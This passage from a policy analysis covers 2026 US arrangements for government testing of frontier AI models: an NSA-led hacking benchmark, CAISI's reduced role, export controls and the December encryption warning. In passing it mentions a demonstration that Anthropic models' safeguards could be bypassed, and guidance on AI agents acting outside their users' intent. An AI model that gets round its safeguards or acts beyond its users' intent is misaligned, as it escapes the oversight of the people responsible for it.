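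By this point, Commerce and national security officials were arguing about who should test models, not whether the government should. The dispute is good evidence that the intelligence agencies had strong backing for a testing role in 2026, but poor evidence that they would have sought one in 2023, before any model had caused such alarm.

### What the order set up

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

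1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking ability using the classified benchmark.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model passes the threshold, consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon as appropriate.
4. If the model passes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
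5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although some news reports count them back from its wider release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to several banks on 31 October and to the public in December. Officials could have it from 1 October. If they found on 20 October that it could take over a well-defended network, they could warn the developer, but the order would give them no power to delay either release.

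Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one anyway without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt.

The threshold depends on what a model can do, which a developer cannot know for certain until it has trained the model. Earlier rules mostly used the amount of computing that went into training, which a developer can calculate in advance. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's is 10²⁵ (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). A computing threshold makes it easier for companies to plan, but it is worse for finding dangerous models because it misses a small model that hacks unusually well, and later training can make a model more capable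 without taking it over the threshold.

The order defines the NSA director's power loosely. It refers to determining "the threshold", then assigns "such a determination" to the director. Literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Defense One and Horizon read it as letting the director decide which models are covered, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director does both.

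The NSA also has less control over the framework than over the threshold, because it has to share the design work with CISA and the Treasury. Commerce has the weakest position of the four. The other three had to consult it, through NIST, when they designed the benchmark and framework, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about the threshold. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations but had no guaranteed say in setting the threshold.

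### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

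Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June to object. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the agency and to publish its findings where possible. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

Both evaluations that Budd cited were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public results. The pause may therefore have deprived outsiders of more information about Chinese models than about American ones, but it still removed a possible check on the NSA.

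The institute continued to publish. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing guidance on AI agents that act outside their users' intent, and in November NIST issued draft guidance on measuring uplift. This guidance is useful to other testers, but the public cannot learn from it how well any particular model hacks.

### Licensing in practice?

The administration soon intervened more forcefully than the order allowed for. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. According to the America First Policy Institute, this followed a demonstration that people could get round the models' safeguards. The controls took Anthropic's leading models off the market for 19 days.

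Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose identities the government knew. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest case that these events amount to de facto licensing, meaning that companies need the government's permission in practice though no law requires it. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together created such a system, though no single step did, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, uses the same description. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached a similar conclusion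 in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The GPT-5.6 episode supports the argument well. OpenAI had planned an open launch, limited it when officials asked, and went ahead with it after they agreed. It would not have needed their approval if it could have ignored the request without consequences. The Anthropic case supports the argument less well, because Commerce used a separate legal power to withdraw models that were already available, which is closer to a product recall than to a licence.

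Neither case shows the NSA's director using the new power. Both restrictions began before the 1 August deadline for the benchmark and framework, and Commerce imposed the export controls. Commerce had lost influence over testing in early June, but it was blocking models by the middle of the month. If the United States has a licensing system, the evidence so far suggests that the White House and Commerce run it more than the NSA does.

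Three days after Trump signed the order, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The two criticisms are compatible because a published law could both require testing and limit what officials may demand, whereas informal pressure does neither reliably.

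### A framework the public cannot read

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that a White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline. The administration decided not to publish it. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by then, but the government had not said how it chose them.

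Later that month the White House told major developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a serious gap if the aim is to limit misuse. A developer can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its safeguards after release, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A warning could therefore keep a dangerous open-weight model out of attackers' hands only if it came before release.

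The exclusion matters less to an agency that mainly wants to use the models or learn what rivals can do with them, since it can download them like anyone else. Officials can also still test such models after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. The reasons for the exclusion are not public, so it would be unfair to assume the NSA's own needs explain it.

In late August, the NSA's Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted access to all the models. Defense One noted that his remark did not show that the programme was fully working or that any developer had supplied a model through it. "Access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or receiving a model for security tests.

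Conner wrote that, by mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the administration was still withholding information about the framework.

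The question about foreign governments affects Britain directly, because AISI also depends on American developers for early access. On 1 December, AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards against hacking switched off. It would have needed OpenAI's help for that, so the framework had evidently not ended their cooperation by then. But the results do not show whether AISI still gets models as early as it used to.

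### The arguments over NSA control

The main argument for giving the job to the NSA is its expertise. Himes described it as the place "where our real computational brains are", and few critics dispute its skill at hacking. It also has secret tools and knowledge of real targets that a civilian tester would struggle to match. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) strongly criticizes the arrangement, but gives a good reason for classifying the benchmark, which is that adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

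Hickok objects that almost nobody outside the intelligence world can check the NSA's judgement. The order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Journalists and researchers cannot get the criteria through freedom of information requests. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety regulation, where officials work from published criteria and leave records that courts can review.

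That comparison is only partly fair, because publishing a drug trial does not help anyone make a weapon, while a list of secret hacking tasks might. De Mooy offers a better one. American export rules have long stated public limits, such as the speed of a processor, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. De Mooy accepts that officials should review powerful models before release, but wants them to:

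- publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review
- set a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power
- give written reasons and allow an appeal to another authority
- report each year how many models they reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

The NSA could publish most of this without revealing much that is secret. If it announced, to use invented figures, that it had reviewed nine models in a year and taken 21 days on average, that would not help anyone break into a network. Written reasons are harder to publish, because explaining why a model failed may reveal how the NSA tested it.

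The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about mistakes. If the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, no qualified outsider can catch an error. The Federation proposes that research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while officials keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The extra check would take time and money, but these centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff. They would be independent of AI developers but less independent of the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and funds much of the centres' work. Even so, an assessor with clearance could have caught mistakes like those that affected the public tests by AISI and DARPA.

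Another criticism is that the order covers only hacking. Uren pointed out that AI companies also worry about models helping people make biological and chemical weapons, which is not the NSA's speciality. Under the order, a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing a pathogen would not count as a covered frontier model. Supporters could reply that the order leaves other agencies free to test for other dangers, and that an agency should judge only what it understands. That defence is reasonable, but it works only if someone else has the staff, access and authority to test for those dangers.

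Another problem is that the NSA's director, who sets the threshold, also leads Cyber Command and so has a use for the models that pass it. During the 30 days of government access, the NSA could look for software flaws to report or to exploit. The order makes this access subject to appropriate "use" and nondisclosure requirements, which could rule out operations against foreign networks. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

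Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. According to Horizon, OpenAI and other American companies argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. They had an interest in the outcome, since a body that cannot block or classify anything is easier for them to deal with. Whatever their motive, their preference supports the British science ministry's 2023 argument that developers might prefer a trusted intermediary to the security services.

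### What the NSA inherited from the institute

The White House gave the NSA this role eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, although CAISI and its predecessor had been testing models since 2024. A plainly dangerous model thus did more to get the NSA involved than almost two years of institute testing. But by then the institute had built several things that the NSA could use.

| Part of the work | At the institute by June 2026 | What passed to the NSA |
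|---|---|---|
| Early access | Agreements with five developers | The precedent, but apparently not the agreements |
| Methods | More than 40 evaluations, and joint work with other agencies | Probably some, though the benchmark is secret |
| Classified tests | Permission in the agreements | Little needed, since the NSA has its own facilities and tools |
| Public results | Reports on some models | None known |
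| Other dangers | Tests for biological and chemical risks | None under the order |

The order does not transfer CAISI's five signed agreements to the NSA. It calls for a new framework, and in late August the NSA was still holding what Defense One described as extensive discussions with developers. It would have had less to discuss if it had taken over the existing agreements. Still, a group of companies was already used to giving government testers unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and that probably saved the NSA some months of negotiation. The US institute had needed nine months from its founding to reach its first agreements, though there was no emergency then to make the companies move faster.

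The evidence on methods is more indirect. The NSA's staff had many chances to learn from CAISI how to test models, such as how to draw out their full ability, through the TRAINS taskforce, the reported joint work on evaluations and the consultation with NIST that the order required. They had less need for CAISI's knowledge of hacking.

The 60-day deadline left very little time to design a benchmark, a threshold and a framework from scratch. The designers must have borrowed heavily, drawn on work that the NSA had begun under the 2024 memorandum, or produced something fairly thin. A mixture is likely, but the secrecy makes it impossible to say how much came from CAISI.

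CAISI kept responsibility for a broader range of risks. In late October, by then renamed CAISSI, it was still working on chemical risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that its partner Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. The June order would have given the NSA no reason to build such a benchmark.

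## The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had each found them while testing unreleased models and reported them privately. The government's role was to judge whether the findings were right and how dangerous they were, and to decide how much to tell the public.

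### What public-key encryption protects

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two strangers on the internet can't easily share a secret key, because an eavesdropper might copy it on the way. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by giving each person a public key and a private key. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it. The private key's owner can also sign data with it, and others can check the signature with the public key. Browsers use these methods to reach a bank's website privately and to confirm that it is really the bank's. Phones use signatures to reject fake software updates, and bitcoin owners use them to authorise payments.

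The two keys are linked by a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. In RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, that calculation is multiplication. It is easy to multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes longer. For the 600-digit numbers that RSA commonly uses, nobody has published a practical way to find the factors with an ordinary computer. Elliptic curve methods rely on a different problem and need shorter keys.

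Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them quickly have failed. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut that recovers the private key in fewer steps than expected, and its importance depends on how many steps remain. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve needs roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose an attacker's computers can do a billion billion steps a second, and someone finds a shortcut (the speed and the shortcuts are invented):

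| Steps needed | Time to find one private key |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (no shortcut) | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | Two weeks |

The first shortcut would astonish mathematicians but would not put any bank accounts at risk. The second would let a well-funded attacker break a few valuable keys a month. Officials can therefore call a discovery valid and serious and still deny that it is an emergency.

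A mathematical weakness in an encryption method is harder to deal with than a software bug, because it affects every program that uses the method, and the usual fix is to switch to another one. Switching doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA (2026) warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and that some devices have cryptography built in so deeply that their owners may have to replace the hardware.

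The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) defines as algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on math problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

### Three sets of findings

In 2026, AI produced three sets of results about cryptography that are easy to confuse, partly because Anthropic was involved in all of them.

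| Made public | Finding | Practical effect | Details published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Better attacks on HAWK, a newer signature method, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES | None on systems in use | Yes |
| 30 November | A theoretical quantum attack related to lattice cryptography | None on systems in use, according to independent cryptographers | Yes |
| 2 December | Weaknesses found separately by OpenAI and Anthropic | Some cryptography now in use is weaker than people thought | No |

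Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the July results, which researchers obtained using Claude Mythos Preview. In March, AISI had found that the leading models still struggled with cryptography in its simulated attacks, so an agency relying on that finding would have been out of date by the summer.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the NSA's warning was not connected to the lattice papers published two days earlier, on 30 November, although many people had assumed it was. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he told journalists that the unpublished discovery was new and valid, concerned other algorithms, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers.

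The government has not named the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA might do as a stopgap. He was drafting in a hurry and relying on an inference, so it would be rash to treat the elliptic curve theory as established. Cloudflare's chief executive was more worried about RSA, according to Constantin (2026) in *Prince*. An engineer who wants a temporary fix before moving to the new standards has to guess which of them is right.

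### From private reports to a public warning

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of 6 December, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies reportedly had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei neither names nor describes a source for this.

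The two companies confirmed part of the account in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December. They wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" and promptly told the US government. They deliberately withheld when the weaknesses were found and did not mention CAISI, so the summer start and CAISI's role rest on Axios's reporting.

The government's own public documents begin on 2 December. The NSA told the owners of national security systems, which hold the most sensitive military and classified data, to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. It said the discoveries and quantum computing together presented a significant threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said on the same day that the disclosures posed no "immediate and widespread threat".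 The two messages are compatible, but a reader who saw only one could become too alarmed or too complacent.

In its technical advisory, the NSA told operators to find and remove several forms of encryption that the government has not approved, some of which protect ordinary websites. The accompanying press release recommended listing every place an organisation uses cryptography, assessing the risks, and buying equipment that can switch algorithms later. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than the AI companies had expected.

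The warning caused a good deal of confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described plunging cryptocurrency prices, soaring cybersecurity shares and experts who couldn't tell how serious the threat was. An unnamed US official said that people did not need to hoard food. The companies' statement three days after the warning was partly an attempt to calm things down. It also set out plans for OpenAI and Anthropic to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

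Britain's NCSC responded twice on 2 December. In *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Woollacott (2026) reports that the agency judged that Anthropic's lattice research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography and advised organisations to keep to its existing timetable. After the American advisory, the NCSC called for urgent action but kept the same timetable, whereas the NSA wanted its audience to go faster than planned. Whitehouse said the next day that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who had made it should go to the NSA.

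On 3 December, NIST (2026), which sets American civilian standards, said that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. That confidence applies only to the replacements, not to the encryption most people use now. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues that NIST should have spoken for the government throughout, with outside cryptographers briefed and free to talk. He has a fair point about trust, since the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them and may benefit from a weakness that other people don't know about.

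### The request to pause

Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, which is the most contentious part of the story and among the least documented. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, one of the two said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The New York Times had already reported the NSA's role in the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. VandeHei attributed the request to the Trump administration and was unsure whether every company had complied.

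Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies:

- people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work
- companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The companies' joint statement confirms that they are strengthening safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography, but it does not mention a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming a pause on the record when he told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". On 8 December the NSA told Axios that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The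 rest of the statement, quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), is about protecting AI companies from foreign spies and neither confirms nor denies a request to pause one line of research. The request probably happened, since several outlets reported it, though they may have relied on some of the same people.

The best reason for a pause is that another country could steal a half-finished attack and complete it. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China would do this with the companies' work. Their fear is credible because the NSA has said publicly that foreign intelligence services are targeting the companies' models, research and staff.

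Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. His objection is supported by estimates, cited by one of Reuters' sources, that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that applies to cryptography, a Chinese model could reach the same ability by about March 2027, when OpenAI and Anthropic might still be replacing their own encryption and slower organisations would barely have started. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third capable laboratory could do so too. The pause could still prevent theft, but it cannot delay discovery by others for long.

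The pause could also interfere with safety testing. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time. If the pause covers those tests, a developer could release a model without knowing that it can break codes. None of the public accounts makes clear how to distinguish research from testing.

### Secret reviews of unreleased models

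VandeHei also made the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". According to the article, the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei again gives no source, and the article does not name the models or explain what rejection meant.

Part of this matches the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Those three models could be much of what "several" refers to. But the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, and two of the three models were already on sale, so these cases don't confirm that the NSA has slowed anything before release. If it has, the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 is less voluntary than its text suggests. The NSA's denial doesn't rule out such delays, because officials could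 hold up one model for three weeks and sincerely believe they were not slowing technology down.

VandeHei also wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to both red-team top models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. It is plausible that no other agency could do both, since the NSA leads the government's work on codes, and its headquarters has tens of thousands of workers and highly classified tools.

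If the claim is only about red-teaming, it is wrong or at least badly overstated. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, and VandeHei himself says the companies took their cryptographic findings to CAISI as well as the NSA. The number of evaluations is weak evidence of their depth, and CAISI may well lack the people to test code-breaking properly. But there is no public evidence of how well the NSA does it either, and its large workforce at Fort Meade does not mean that it has many people testing models.

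### Checking a discovery and testing a model

The agencies did not need a capability test to issue the December warning. The developers had already tested the models, and the remaining task was to check a piece of mathematics, which requires cryptographers, not a cyber range. Some attacks are easier to check than others. A blog post on Anthropic's July results, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the key. A subtle speed-up is harder to confirm because, even if a computer checks the proof, an expert still has to decide whether it proves the theorem that matters.

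A test would have helped officials with their next decision, how quickly everyone must switch. Testers could give the same problem to models that are already on sale or free to download. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the unreleased model finds the weakness in 30 of 100 attempts, the best model on sale in two and the best downloadable model in none. Officials would then know that some customers might already be able to find it, that the new safeguards were urgent, and that they should repeat the test on each new downloadable model. Without such results, a 2027 deadline rests largely on a guess about what attackers' models can do.

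The testers would have to know the secret answer to grade the attempts, so most outsiders could not run the test. CAISI and the NSA could run one together under CAISI's existing agreements, though it is not publicly known whether they have. A government test would also reduce reliance on developers' honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic reported what they found, but a company that feared a delayed launch might search less thoroughly or report more slowly.

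The case fits an intelligence mandate very well because codes are the NSA's oldest area of work. The agency would have wanted to know about these weaknesses even if nobody had worried about AI catastrophes. The NCSC learned of them through the intelligence partnership, which did not depend on AISI, although AISI tests both companies' models.

It also fits a mandate for catastrophic risk, though less directly. One broken algorithm can expose banks, hospitals and software updates in many countries at once, which is much closer to a catastrophe than a single hacked company. Britain founded its institute to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI, and a model that unexpectedly weakens the internet's encryption is a very clear example of such a surprise. The two mandates differ on what to do with the findings. A body concerned with catastrophe would want every exposed organisation to know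 which algorithm to replace, while an intelligence agency has reasons, some of them good, to keep that quiet. The public warning in December did not name the algorithm.
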